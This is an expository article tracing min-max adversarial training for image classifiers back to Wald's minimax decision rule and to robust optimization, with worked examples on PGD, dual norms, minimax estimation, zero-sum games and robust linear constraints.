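# The robust optimization origins of min-max adversarial training

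## What min-max adversarial training does

Min-max adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, hostile changes to an input do not change the model's answer. Ordinary training adjusts a model to do well on unaltered examples. In the min-max method, an algorithm first searches for the change to each example, within set limits, that raises the model's error most, and the model is then adjusted using the changed examples. The best-known version comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to networks that recognise images. The paper presents the method as a case of robust optimization, the branch of applied mathematics that looks for decisions that hold up when the data of a problem may vary, and traces such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who began publishing on the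 subject in 1939.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes an input and returns a label. In image recognition, the input x is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, and the label y names what the picture shows. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers use for simple tests, x has 784 entries (28 rows of 28 grey pixels) and y is one of ten digits. The classifier computes the label using a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. A neural network is a formula of this kind, built in layers and often with millions of parameters.

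A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a classifier with parameters θ does on input x when the correct label is y. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, which is near zero when the model gives the correct label a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Standard training looks for the θ that makes the average loss over the training examples small. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimization. It uses the average over the training examples as an estimate of the average over D, the distribution they come from.

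Training uses gradients to search for θ. On a hillside, the gradient is an arrow that points straight uphill and is longer where the slope is steeper. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a small step in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. The loss also has a gradient with respect to the network's input, with one entry per pixel, and an attacker can follow it uphill to increase the loss.

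Whether such steps reach the best point depends on the shape of the function. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, and the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. In symbols, f(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ t f(u) + (1 − t) f(v) for all points u and v and every t between 0 and 1. A concave function is shaped like a dome; *Convex Optimization* defines f as concave if −f is convex. When no small step can lower a convex function, or raise a concave one, the current point is the best there is. The loss of a neural network is neither convex in the parameters nor concave in the input.

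### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered within set limits so that a model misclassifies it. The slides for Mądry and Kolter's tutorial *Adversarial Robustness* show a photograph of a pig, which a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. They then add a pattern that looks like static, multiplied by 0.005. The picture looks the same to a person, but the network labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

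The pattern looks like static, but random noise of the same size rarely fools a network. To find a pattern that does, an attacker holds θ fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, whereas training holds the examples fixed and changes θ to lower it. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (2018), Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues argue that the success of such attacks should not be surprising. Standard training minimizes the average loss over inputs drawn from D, without accounting for an adversary, so a model can have a low average loss and still fail on inputs chosen by an attacker.

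### Measuring the size of a change

"Small" needs a definition, and a norm supplies one. A norm is a rule that gives a list of numbers a single non-negative size. Three of them recur in the literature, here with the vector (3, −4) as an example:

| Norm | Rule | Size of (3, −4) | Outline of all vectors of size 1, in the plane | Dual norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | largest absolute entry | 4 | square | absolute-sum |
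| Euclidean | square root of the sum of squares | 5 | circle | Euclidean |
| Absolute-sum | sum of the absolute entries | 7 | diamond | maximum |

A limit of ε on the maximum norm lets every pixel change by up to ε. A limit on the absolute-sum norm caps the total change across all pixels, which an attacker may concentrate in a few of them. The Euclidean norm is straight-line distance.

The last column gives the dual norm of a fixed vector g, which is the largest value its inner product with δ can reach when δ has norm at most one. The inner product is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For g = (3, −4) and the maximum norm, the best choice is δ = (1, −1), which gives 3 + 4 = 7, the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. El Ghaoui shows in *Hyper-Textbook* that under this norm the signs of g's entries always give the best δ. Under the Euclidean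 norm, the best δ points in the same direction as g and gives 5. Under the absolute-sum norm, the best δ is nonzero only where g has its largest absolute value, and it gives 4.

Dual norms solve the attacker's problem exactly for a linear model. Such a model computes a score w·x, with one weight per pixel. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can raise the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If all 784 weights of a digit classifier have size 1 and ε is 0.1, the score rises by 78.4, although no pixel changes by more than a tenth of the range from black to white. If the attacker chooses the signs at random instead, most contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 2.8. So even a model this simple has both features of the pig photograph,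 a large effect from a tiny change and near-immunity to random noise.

### The objective

Min-max adversarial training replaces the average loss with another quantity. With the model's parameters θ, an example x with label y, a change δ to the example, and a set S of allowed changes, the objective is:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The expression is easiest to read from the inside out. L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss on the altered input, measured against the original label because an imperceptible change does not alter what the image shows. "Max over δ in S" is the largest loss that any change in the perturbation set S can cause on this one example, and the search for that δ is called the inner maximization. E is the average over examples drawn from D, or in practice over the training examples. "Min over θ" is the outer minimization, which chooses the parameters that make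 this average of worst-case losses as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues call the whole expression a saddle point problem, after a surface that rises in one direction and falls in another.

The maximum is inside the minimum, so the adversary moves second. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that the attacker knows the model's parameters θ in full and fits the attack to them. A model that does well under this rule therefore doesn't depend on keeping its parameters secret. The objective takes the worst perturbation for each example separately, then averages the resulting losses with equal weight, so it is worst-case over perturbations but not over which examples appear.

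If the loss under this objective were near zero, no change in S could fool the model on more than a negligible share of inputs, but this would give no protection against changes outside S. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025), a paper on networks that are both robust and compact, still states the same min-max problem and counts adversarial training among the main effective approaches in practice.

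### One round of training

In practice, the algorithm approximates the inner maximum, because nobody can compute it exactly for a large network at every training step. With the maximum norm and a limit of ε per pixel, one round runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels, say a hundred.
2. For each image, pick a random starting point in the perturbation set: add to every pixel its own random number between −ε and ε.
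3. Hold θ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image. Raise each pixel by a small fixed amount where the gradient is positive, and lower it by the same amount where the gradient is negative.
4. Project back: if a pixel now differs from its original value by more than ε, return it to the limit. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times.
5. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to θ, and take one step against it.

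Steps 2 to 4 are projected gradient descent, or PGD (the steps increase the loss, which is equivalent to descent on the negative loss). For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and took 40 steps of 0.01. A pixel with original value 0.50 can then take any value between 0.20 and 0.80. If it starts at 0.79 and the gradient stays positive, the first step moves it to 0.80. The second moves it to 0.81, and the projection returns it to 0.80, where it stays until the gradient changes sign. Each parameter update requires 40 gradients with respect to the images, which ordinary training does not need.

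The search starts at a random point because, if it always began at the unaltered image, training could flatten the loss at exactly that point while leaving it steep a short distance away. An attack starting from the unaltered image would then have little gradient to follow. Mądry and colleagues see no need for several starts per batch, because training returns to each image many times and picks a new start each time.

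Step 5 needs justification because the worst perturbation may change once θ changes, so it is not obvious that a step computed on the old perturbations lowers the worst-case loss. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem on the gradients of maxima, whose conditions neural networks do not fully meet. The step looks like ordinary training on altered images, and the 2018 lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues compare it to data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly shifted or rotated copies of images. Replacing the maximum over δ with an average over random transformations gives the objective of data augmentation.

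### Six parts and their origins

Min-max adversarial training has six parts, which may have different histories. The criterion is to judge a model by the worst allowed change to its input. The perturbation set defines which changes are allowed. The inner search looks for the worst of them, but it may miss the maximum because, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes, the loss is not concave in the perturbation for most modern kinds of model. The outer update then adjusts θ using the altered inputs. Scale covers the size of the network and the computation needed for the extra gradients. The last part is the guarantee, or what can be concluded from a low loss, and it is limited because the inner search is approximate. If PGD reaches a loss of 0.1 on an image, the true maximum is at least 0.1, and a better search might find a higher loss. A proof of robustness needs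 an upper bound, and *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes a separate family of methods that compute one by replacing the inner problem with an easier convex problem.

It is not fully clear how much of min-max adversarial training came from statistics and robust optimization, and how much deep-learning researchers invented or rediscovered. A citation or an author's own account can document a connection, but a matching formula shows only a resemblance, because people working on the same problem can arrive at the same formula independently. Mądry and colleagues cite three works by Wald and the 2009 textbook *Robust Optimization* by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski. They also credit two 2015 papers, one by Huang and colleagues and one by Shaham and colleagues, with having considered a version of the min-max problem for adversarial training. These citations show that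 they knew of the earlier work, but not whether they built the method from it or noticed the similarity afterwards. The evidence for other links is weaker. Later slides by Mądry and Kolter list work on adversarial inputs from 2004 onwards, including a 2006 paper by Globerson and Roweis, but the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues cites none of those early papers. Later authors may also leave out some of the history. *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex-nonconcave minEmax problems* (2025), a paper in mathematical optimization, cites no work on the problem from before 2014 when it introduces adversarially robust training.

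## Wald's minimax rule and the worst-case objective

Mądry and colleagues trace their objective back to Wald's theory of how to make decisions from data when nobody knows exactly what process produced the data. Wald, a mathematician who became a professor of statistics at Columbia University, published the main ideas in a 1939 paper, extended them in 1945 and published a book on the general theory in 1950. His criterion is close to the one in adversarial training, but his opponent is weaker because it must choose before seeing the data.

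### Losses, risks and the minimax rule

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) explains the theory using the example of a batch of manufactured goods in which an unknown proportion p of the units is defective. Inspecting every unit costs too much, so an inspector tests a random sample and then accepts or rejects the whole batch.

Statisticians now call the true distribution of the observations, F, the state of nature. The inspector knows only that F belongs to some class Ω of distributions, and in this example p alone determines F. A loss function W(F, d) gives the loss from decision d when F is true. In Wald's example, the loss from accepting the lot is proportional to p − p₀ when p exceeds a tolerable level p₀, and the loss from rejecting it is proportional to p₀ − p when p is below that level. A decision rule δ assigns a decision to every sample the inspector might see, such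 as "accept if no more than two units in fifty are defective". Wald's rules can also specify when to stop sampling and make some choices at random.

The risk r(F, δ) is the average loss of rule δ over the samples that F can produce, plus the average cost of sampling. Each rule has a separate risk for every state F. Wald calls one rule uniformly better than another if its risk is no higher in every state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule is uniformly better. Admissibility rarely settles the choice, because many admissible rules do well in some states and badly in others.

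A statistician who has a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the states, can average each rule's risk over the prior and pick the rule with the lowest average. Wald calls this a Bayes solution. He thought that in many problems no such prior exists, or that the experimenter does not know it. The minimax rule needs no prior. It judges each δ by its largest risk and selects the δ for which this is smallest:

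min over δ of [ max over F in Ω of r(F, δ) ]

Wald studied the minimax rule because he considered it a generally reasonable choice for an experimenter without a prior, and because he needed it to prove theorems about admissible rules. He also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax rule is the Bayes solution for the least favourable prior, which is the prior for which the lowest achievable average risk is highest.

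### A coin tossed four times

For example, suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability p. We estimate p from the number of heads X in four tosses, and the loss is the squared error. The obvious estimate, X/4, equals p on average, so its risk is its variance, p(1 − p)/4. This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1/16 when p is 1/2.

The estimate (X + 1)/6 pulls every answer towards 1/2. With no heads it gives 1/6 instead of 0, and with four heads it gives 5/6 instead of 1. Its average value is (4p + 1)/6, which differs from p by (1 − 2p)/6, and its variance is 4p(1 − p)/36. The risk is the variance plus the square of that difference:

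[ 4p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)² ] / 36 = 1/36

The terms in p cancel because (1 − 2p)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p). The risk is therefore the same whatever the coin.

| True p | Risk of X/4 | Risk of (X + 1)/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.0278 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.0225 | 0.0278 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.0400 | 0.0278 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0278 |

Under the minimax rule, (X + 1)/6 is better than X/4 because its largest risk is 1/36, compared with 1/16 for X/4. No other estimate has a smaller maximum, which can be shown by assuming that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Win-Vector's *Solving a coin-flip l2 mimimax estimation problem* derives the best estimate under this uniform prior as (h + 1)/(n + 2) for h heads in n tosses, which is (X + 1)/6 for four tosses. Any other estimate has an average risk of at least 1/36 under this prior, so its largest risk is also at least 1/36. Lecture notes from Duke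 University state the general result that a Bayes rule with constant risk is minimax.

The uniform prior is also least favourable here. Under any other prior, the statistician could still use (X + 1)/6 and have an average risk of 1/36, so the best rule for that prior has an average risk of at most 1/36. Notes from Lund University give the same argument in general form.

*Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1950) gives the solution for any number of tosses. As presented in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), the minimax estimate moves X/n towards 1/2 by a fraction 1/(1 + √n) of the distance and has a constant risk of 1/(4(1 + √n)²). For four tosses, the fraction is one third and the risk is 1/36.

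### A game against Nature

Wald's book also treats the decision problem as a zero-sum game. The experimenter chooses δ, and an imaginary opponent, Nature, chooses F. Neither knows the other's choice, and the experimenter pays Nature the risk r(F, δ). A prior is then a randomized strategy for Nature, and the least favourable prior is Nature's minimax strategy.

Wald credits the theory of such games to the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann had worked it out for players with finitely many options, but p in the coin problem can take infinitely many values, so Wald devotes the second chapter of his book to extending the theory. He had already published theorems of this kind in a paper with the same title as the book, *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949). That paper relaxed the assumptions of his earlier work.

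Wald's later theory owed a documented debt to von Neumann, but it is less clear how much the minimax rule owed to him when Wald first proposed it. By Wald's account, his 1939 paper introduced the loss and risk functions and studied minimax and Bayes solutions, and he recognized the relationship to games in 1945. Jacob Wolfowitz, Wald's student and later collaborator, judged the 1939 paper "probably Wald's most important single paper", according to the University of St Andrews' *Abraham Wald*. According to another biographical text at the University of St Andrews, the paper also contains the least favourable prior, and opinions differ on whether its minimax principle depended on von Neumann's 1928 paper on games.

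Wald saw one flaw in the analogy: "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk. He still thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for an experimenter who doesn't know Nature's choice to behave as if Nature did wish to maximize the risk.

### One perturbation for each example

In adversarial training, the classifier is the decision rule, the image is the observation, and an attacker takes Nature's place. But Nature fixes one distribution for the whole experiment and never sees the sample. The attacker sees each image and fits a perturbation to it, which moves the maximum inside the average. If the attacker had to choose a single perturbation for all images, as Nature must choose a single state, the objective would be:

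min over θ of [ max over δ in S of E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ] ]

Adversarial training instead takes the maximum for each example and then averages. Two data points show the difference. Each input is a single number, and the classifier answers "positive" above 0 and "negative" below. One example is at 1 with the label "positive", and the other is at −1 with the label "negative". The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and an attacker may shift an input by up to 1.5 in either direction.

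A shared shift of 1.5 moves the examples to 2.5 and 0.5. The classifier gets the second one wrong, so the average loss is 1/2. A shared shift of −1.5 moves them to −0.5 and −2.5, and the classifier gets only the first one wrong. No shared shift raises the average loss above 1/2. An attacker who can shift each example separately can move the first to −0.5 and the second to 0.5. The classifier then gets both wrong, and the average loss is 1.

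The average of the examples' maximum losses is never smaller than the maximum of their average loss under a shared perturbation, because no example's loss can exceed its own maximum. The two are equal when a single perturbation is worst for every example. A shared perturbation is a reasonable model of an equipment fault, such as a camera that brightens every picture by the same amount, but it understates what someone can do by editing each picture separately.

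It understates the danger more for some classifiers than for others. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues point out that the worst perturbation for a linear classifier is the same for every example of a class, so an attacker needs only two shifts, one for each class. In a neural network, the gradient of the loss varies from image to image, so the worst perturbation usually does too.

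### The same objective as a worst case over distributions

Adversarial training becomes a case of Wald's rule again if Ω is enlarged to include every distribution that an attacker can produce from D by moving each example within S without changing its label. The largest average loss over this Ω equals the average of the examples' maximum losses. No distribution in Ω can give a higher average, because no example's loss can exceed its own maximum, and an attacker reaches this average by applying the worst perturbation to each example. *Robust Machine Learning via Privacy/Rate-Distortion Theory* (Wang, Aeron and colleagues, 2021) states this equality for perturbation sets defined by a distance limit, and also lets the attacker choose perturbations at random.

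Such an Ω can be described using a transport distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are by how far one must move probability, like sand between heaps, to turn the first into the second. If the distance is the farthest that any probability moves, under the plan that makes this maximum as small as possible, then Ω is the set of all distributions within distance ε of D.

The equivalence requires S to consist of all perturbations up to size ε under one distance, with changing an example's label counted as an infinite distance. Each example must also have a worst perturbation, which is guaranteed if the loss is continuous and S is closed and bounded. A continuous distribution of examples adds the technical condition that the attacker's choices together form a valid probability distribution.

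Limiting only the average distance that examples move gives a different problem. With the two examples at 1 and −1, if neither may move by more than 0.6, neither can cross 0 and the loss is zero. If 0.6 is only a limit on the average, an attacker can leave one example alone and move the other by 1.2, across 0, which raises the average loss to 1/2. Wang and colleagues show that replacing the limit for each example with a limit on the average can only strengthen the attacker. The average version corresponds to the more familiar 1-Wasserstein distance, which later methods of penalized distributional training draw on.

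### The order of moves

In the min-max objective the defender moves first and the attacker replies. Suppose a defender has two classifiers, and an attacker knows two ways to alter a certain image. Attack A fools only classifier 2, and attack B fools only classifier 1. The defender's losses are:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Classifier 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the defender commits to a classifier first, the attacker picks the attack that fools it, and the loss is 1, which is the min-max value. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the classifier that withstands the attack, and the loss is 0, which is the max-min value. In any game, the max-min value is at most the min-max value, because seeing the opponent's move before choosing never hurts a player.

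The gap closes if the players can randomize their choices. If the defender uses classifier 1 with probability q, and the attacker knows q but not which classifier will be drawn, attack A causes an average loss of 1 − q and attack B causes an average loss of q. The larger of these is smallest at q = 1/2, where both are 1/2. An attacker who picks between A and B with a fair coin likewise secures an average loss of 1/2 whatever the defender does. Game theorists call a definite choice a pure strategy and a probability distribution over choices a mixed strategy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in every finite zero-sum game, the order of moves does not affect the value when both players may use mixed strategies.

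A saddle point of a zero-sum game, also called a Nash equilibrium, is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The pair of fair coins is a saddle point of the game above, but no pair of pure strategies is, because for any choice of classifier and attack, one player would gain by switching.

For classification, Wang and colleagues prove a minimax theorem under conditions that are easy to compare with a real network:

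- There are finitely many inputs and labels, and the loss is cross-entropy. (A second theorem covers continuous inputs.)
- The attacker chooses from a closed set of distributions that also contains every mixture of its members.
- The defender may give any label probabilities to any input, with no restriction to what some network can compute.

The value is then the same whichever side moves first. It equals the greatest uncertainty about the label that the attacker can create, measured by the label's conditional entropy given the input. If the attacker's worst distribution covers every possible input, the best classifier reports the label probabilities under that distribution. This classifier is the Bayes solution for the attacker's least favourable choice, as in Wald's theory.

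Without mixtures the theorem can fail. In an example from the same paper, the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 4. The clean inputs 0, 2 and 4 are equally likely and have different labels, and an attacker may move an input by at most 1. The attacker's best plan is to move 0 to 1 and 4 to 3, so that 2 can be confused with either of them. An attacker who moves first and must treat every 2 alike could, for example, send them all to 1. The defender then knows that every 3 was a 4, and the defender's lowest achievable loss is (2/3) ln 2, about 0.46. If the attacker instead sends each 2 to 1 or 3 with equal probability, that loss is about 0.64. An attacker who moves second can also achieve 0.64 without randomizing.

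Mądry and colleagues' name for their objective, the saddle point problem, is loose when applied to a single deterministic network. A saddle point requires the min-max and max-min values to be equal. The min-max value is meaningful without one, since it is the lowest worst-case loss a defender can achieve when attacks come after the model is published. But a network with a fixed architecture cannot produce every assignment of label probabilities, and its loss is neither convex in its parameters nor concave in the perturbation. The usual minimax theorems therefore don't apply, and nothing guarantees that training can settle on parameters and perturbations that neither side could improve by changing its own choice.

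### Randomized classifiers and equilibria

The defender in the table would halve the worst-case loss by drawing a classifier at random for each image, provided the attacker cannot see the outcome of the draw before choosing a perturbation. The benefit of randomizing also depends on the loss. Hodges and Lehmann showed in 1950 that a statistician gains nothing from randomizing when the loss is a convex function of the estimate, because averaging the estimates does at least as well. Cross-entropy is convex in the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label, so a model that averages the label probabilities of two networks has a cross-entropy no larger than the average loss from choosing between them at random, under every perturbation. However, the averaged model is usually more complicated than either network, and the argument doesn't apply to the error rate, because a count of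 wrong answers is not convex.

Researchers have since studied adversarial classification explicitly as a zero-sum game. Balcan and colleagues survey this work, including papers by Pinot and colleagues (2020) and Meunier and colleagues (2021). They report that Pinot's group showed the game has no Nash equilibrium when classifier and attacker are both deterministic, assuming the attacker changes an image only when doing so would alter the model's answer. Balcan and colleagues also report that Pal and Vidal (2020) found an equilibrium between FGSM, an attack that takes one step along the sign of the gradient, and randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input.

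Balcan and colleagues analyse an attacker who perturbs every example, whether or not the answer changes. In their game the classifier is linear, the features are independent given the label, and each feature's averages in the two classes have equal size and opposite sign. They call a feature non-robust if the size of its average is no larger than the limit on the perturbation, so that an attacker can cancel it out. The players take turns, with the attacker finding the worst perturbations for the current classifier and the defender then finding the best classifier for the perturbed data.

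This procedure may never converge. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, and an attacker may change it by 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers it in the positive class and raises it in the negative class, so the averages become −0.2 and 0.2. The positive class now has the lower average, so the defender's best reply is a zero or negative weight. If the weight is negative, the attacker reverses the shifts, and the averages become 0.4 and −0.4. The defender's best reply is then a zero or positive weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that the classifier fails to converge for a family of data distributions with many non-robust features, given strong enough regularization (a penalty on large weights).

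Yet the same game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. If the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its average, the feature carries no information about the label and the defender gives it zero weight. The attacker then has no reason to change the shift, because a feature with zero weight cannot affect the loss. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all non-robust features. One can find a robust classifier directly by expressing the worst perturbation in terms of the weights, substituting it into the objective and minimizing the result. In an experiment with 10,000 synthetic training examples, the classifier trained by having the attacker and defender take turns had perfect accuracy on clean test data and zero accuracy under attack.

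The convergence proof covers complete best replies, in which the defender trains to the optimum against fixed perturbations before the attacker moves again. The training procedure of Mądry and colleagues instead takes one small step in θ and then searches for new perturbations, so the proof doesn't establish that their procedure cycles. But it does show that following the description "find attacks, then train on them" may not solve the min-max problem, even for a linear classifier whose worst perturbations have an exact formula.

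### Objections to the worst case

Leonard Savage, whose book first appeared in 1954, gave some of the best-known criticisms of Wald's rule. He observes that Wald never argued for it and said only that it might appeal to some people. In one example, a man suspects that his ladder is defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 if it is not. To minimize his largest possible expected loss, he must throw the old ladder away even if it does well in a test that can be wrong, because any chance of using a defective ladder raises that loss above 1.

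Savage's remedy was to measure loss as the shortfall from the best choice in the same state. Buying a new ladder then has a loss of 2 if the old one is sound, and using the old one when it is defective has a loss of 9, so a good test can lower the maximum loss. Savage says Wald always stated the rule in terms of raw costs but treated as typical the problems in which every state has some decision with zero loss. In those problems, the two versions agree. Savage credits the statistician Herman Chernoff with pointing out that the shortfall version also has a weakness. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the existing options is best.

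Adversarial training uses the raw loss, so it can have the ladder problem. If ε were 0.5 on MNIST, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniformly grey image. With ten equally common digits, any classifier would then have a worst-case loss of at least ln 10, about 2.3. A classifier that ignores the image and gives every digit a probability of one tenth has exactly this loss, so no other classifier is better by the min-max criterion. The limit of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used rules out this attack. Choosing an uncertainty set that is neither trivial nor too conservative is a central concern of robust optimization.

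Savage still saw difficulties with the minimax rule when it was applied to shortfall. With 100,000 tosses of a coin, the minimax estimate improves on the risk of X/n by only 0.64% when p is 1/2, and it does worse once p is more than about 0.04 away from 1/2. At p = 0.6, X/n has a 3.5% advantage. He calculated that anyone who gives less than an 84% probability to p being between 0.4 and 0.6 should prefer X/n. He concluded that the minimax rule is "at best a rule of thumb", and in the preface to the later edition he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics. He allowed, however, that the rule can be attractive when the guaranteed maximum loss is small and other choices could lead to a much larger one.

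These objections are much weaker when there is a real attacker. Wald had to ask his readers to imagine an opponent who wants to maximize the risk, but such opponents exist in computer security. In the coin problem, nothing pushes p towards 1/2, where X/n does worst, so it makes sense to ask how likely values near 1/2 are. An attacker who could set p would choose 1/2. Similarly, someone who knows a network's parameters and benefits from its mistakes will look for the perturbations that cause them, however rare those perturbations are in ordinary data.

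Most images that a deployed network receives come from people who are not attacking it, and a robust classifier may have a higher loss on those images than a classifier trained without attacks. Wang and colleagues give a formula for this extra loss under cross-entropy. A robust classifier's loss on clean data is the lowest possible loss plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its label probabilities are from the true ones. In the example with the numbers 0 to 4, the divergence can be zero because no attack on one clean input can reach another. The extra loss arises where an attacker can turn examples of one class into inputs that normally belong to another. A real attacker may also aim to cause a wrong answer rather than to maximize cross-entropy, and some researchers have proposed replacing the zero-sum game for that reason.

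## Uncertainty sets and robust counterparts in robust optimization

Wald's rule defines the best decision against a worst case, but that decision can be hard to compute when a problem has thousands of unknowns. Researchers in robust optimization found ways to compute it for large classes of problems, mostly from the late 1990s onwards. In their version, the opponent picks numbers from a set instead of picking a probability distribution, and they looked for sets for which the worst case has a formula.

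### Small errors in the data

Solving an optimization problem means choosing values for variables that maximize or minimize an objective subject to constraints. In a linear program, the objective is a weighted sum of the variables, and each constraint limits such a sum. For example, a factory may make x₁ units of one product, which take 2 hours of machine time each, and x₂ units of another, which take 3 hours each. If 12 hours are available, the factory seeks the highest profit subject to 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 12.

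The hours per unit are estimates, called nominal values. The most profitable plan usually uses all 12 hours, so it fails if a unit takes slightly longer than expected. In *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, Nemirovski (2012) notes that the traditional approach ignores errors of a fraction of a percent, even though they can make the optimal solution badly violate its constraints.

*Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) gives an extreme example, in which an antenna is designed by choosing a weight for each of 40 concentric rings. The signal must stay between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions, and the goal is to minimize the largest signal in unwanted directions. The optimal weights reduce it to 0.018. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then simulated 100 such antennas with a random error of at most 0.1% in every weight, and the largest unwanted signal was between 97 and 536. Errors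 of 0.1% can add 97 to the signal only if the absolute values of the rings' contributions total about 97,000 or more, so these contributions must cancel almost exactly in the optimal design.

They also examined 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a library of test problems. They treated the coefficients that looked like measurements as uncertain and changed them by random errors of 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimal solution then violated some constraint by more than half of the constraint's limit.

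Random errors are enough to ruin the antenna, whereas the pig photograph needed a chosen perturbation. This difference affects which uncertainty set makes sense.

### The robust counterpart of one constraint

The uncertainty set U contains all the values of the data that a decision must withstand. The robust counterpart of a problem requires each constraint to hold for every value in U. For a single linear constraint with coefficients a and limit b, it is:

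a·x ≤ b for every a in U

Here x is the decision and a is the data, whereas in adversarial training x is the data and θ is the decision. The counterpart contains infinitely many constraints, one for each a in U. All of them hold exactly when the one with the largest left side holds. If ā is the nominal value and a = ā + δ, the counterpart becomes:

ā·x + [ max over δ of δ·x ] ≤ b

The term in brackets is an inner maximization, with the decision held fixed. It is linear in δ, so dual norms solve it as they solve the attacker's problem for a linear classifier. Suppose that coefficient j has a radius r_j, which measures how far it may deviate. Three common sets give three formulas:

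- In a box, every coefficient may deviate by up to its radius, independently of the others. The maximum is the sum of all the terms r_j|x_j|.
- In an ellipsoid with the radii as semi-axes, the sum of the squares (δ_j/r_j)² is at most 1. The maximum is the square root of the sum of the terms r_j²x_j².
- In a budget set, at most Γ coefficients may deviate, each by up to its radius. The maximum is the sum of the Γ largest terms r_j|x_j|.

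In the factory example, suppose the radii are 0.2 and 0.6. The plan x = (3, 2) uses exactly 12 hours at the nominal values, and its two terms r_j|x_j| are 0.6 and 1.2.

| Uncertainty set | Worst coefficients | Hours added | Left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal) | (2, 3) | 0 | 12 |
| Box | (2.2, 3.6) | 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8 | 13.8 |
| Ellipsoid | (2.09, 3.54) | √(0.36 + 1.44) ≈ 1.34 | 13.34 |
| Budget, Γ = 1 | (2, 3.6) | 1.2 | 13.2 |

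The plan breaks the 12-hour limit under all three sets. If the factory keeps the two products in the same proportion, it must cut production by 13.0% to stay within the limit under the box set, 10.1% under the ellipsoid and 9.1% under the budget set.

The box counterpart contains absolute values, so it isn't a linear constraint. To make it linear, we can add variables y₁ and y₂, require −y_j ≤ x_j ≤ y_j, and write 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.2y₁ + 0.6y₂ ≤ 12. Each y_j is then at least |x_j|, and a larger y_j only makes the last constraint harder to meet. The result is an ordinary linear program with two more variables. The ellipsoid gives a convex constraint with a square root, which standard software can handle.

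More complicated sets require duality, a theorem that pairs a maximization problem with a minimization problem that has the same optimal value. Replacing a maximum on the left of a "≤" sign with the equivalent minimum avoids checking every δ, because a single point with a low enough value proves that the constraint holds. For the budget set, the largest number of added hours equals the smallest value of Γz + p₁ + p₂ for non-negative z, p₁ and p₂ that satisfy z + p_j ≥ r_j|x_j|. In the example with Γ = 1, setting z = 1.2 and both p_j to zero gives 1.2, which proves that no single deviation can add more than 1.2 hours. Software can search for x, z, p₁ and p₂ at the same time, without solving an inner maximization.

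Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use duality to prove that the robust counterpart of a linear program is again a linear program if a finite list of linear inequalities describes a bounded uncertainty set. They also show that ellipsoids and their intersections lead to conic quadratic programs, and that sets described by matrix inequalities lead to semidefinite programs, both of which are convex. The size of the robust counterpart grows only polynomially with the size of the original problem and the description of the set.

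In a problem with several constraints, each constraint is evaluated at its own worst case, even if the worst data for two constraints cannot occur together. This does not make the solution more conservative, because all the constraints hold for all the data exactly when each constraint holds for all the data. It can when an objective adds up many uncertain terms, because perturbing each term separately can make the total worse than any shared perturbation could.

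### From Soyster to the 2009 textbook

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski credit Allen Soyster with studying linear programs under interval (box) uncertainty in 1973. Soyster let the coefficients of each variable, across all the constraints, vary together within a convex set. Within a single constraint, however, each coefficient belongs to a different variable, so they can all take their worst values at once, which makes the model as cautious as one with box uncertainty.

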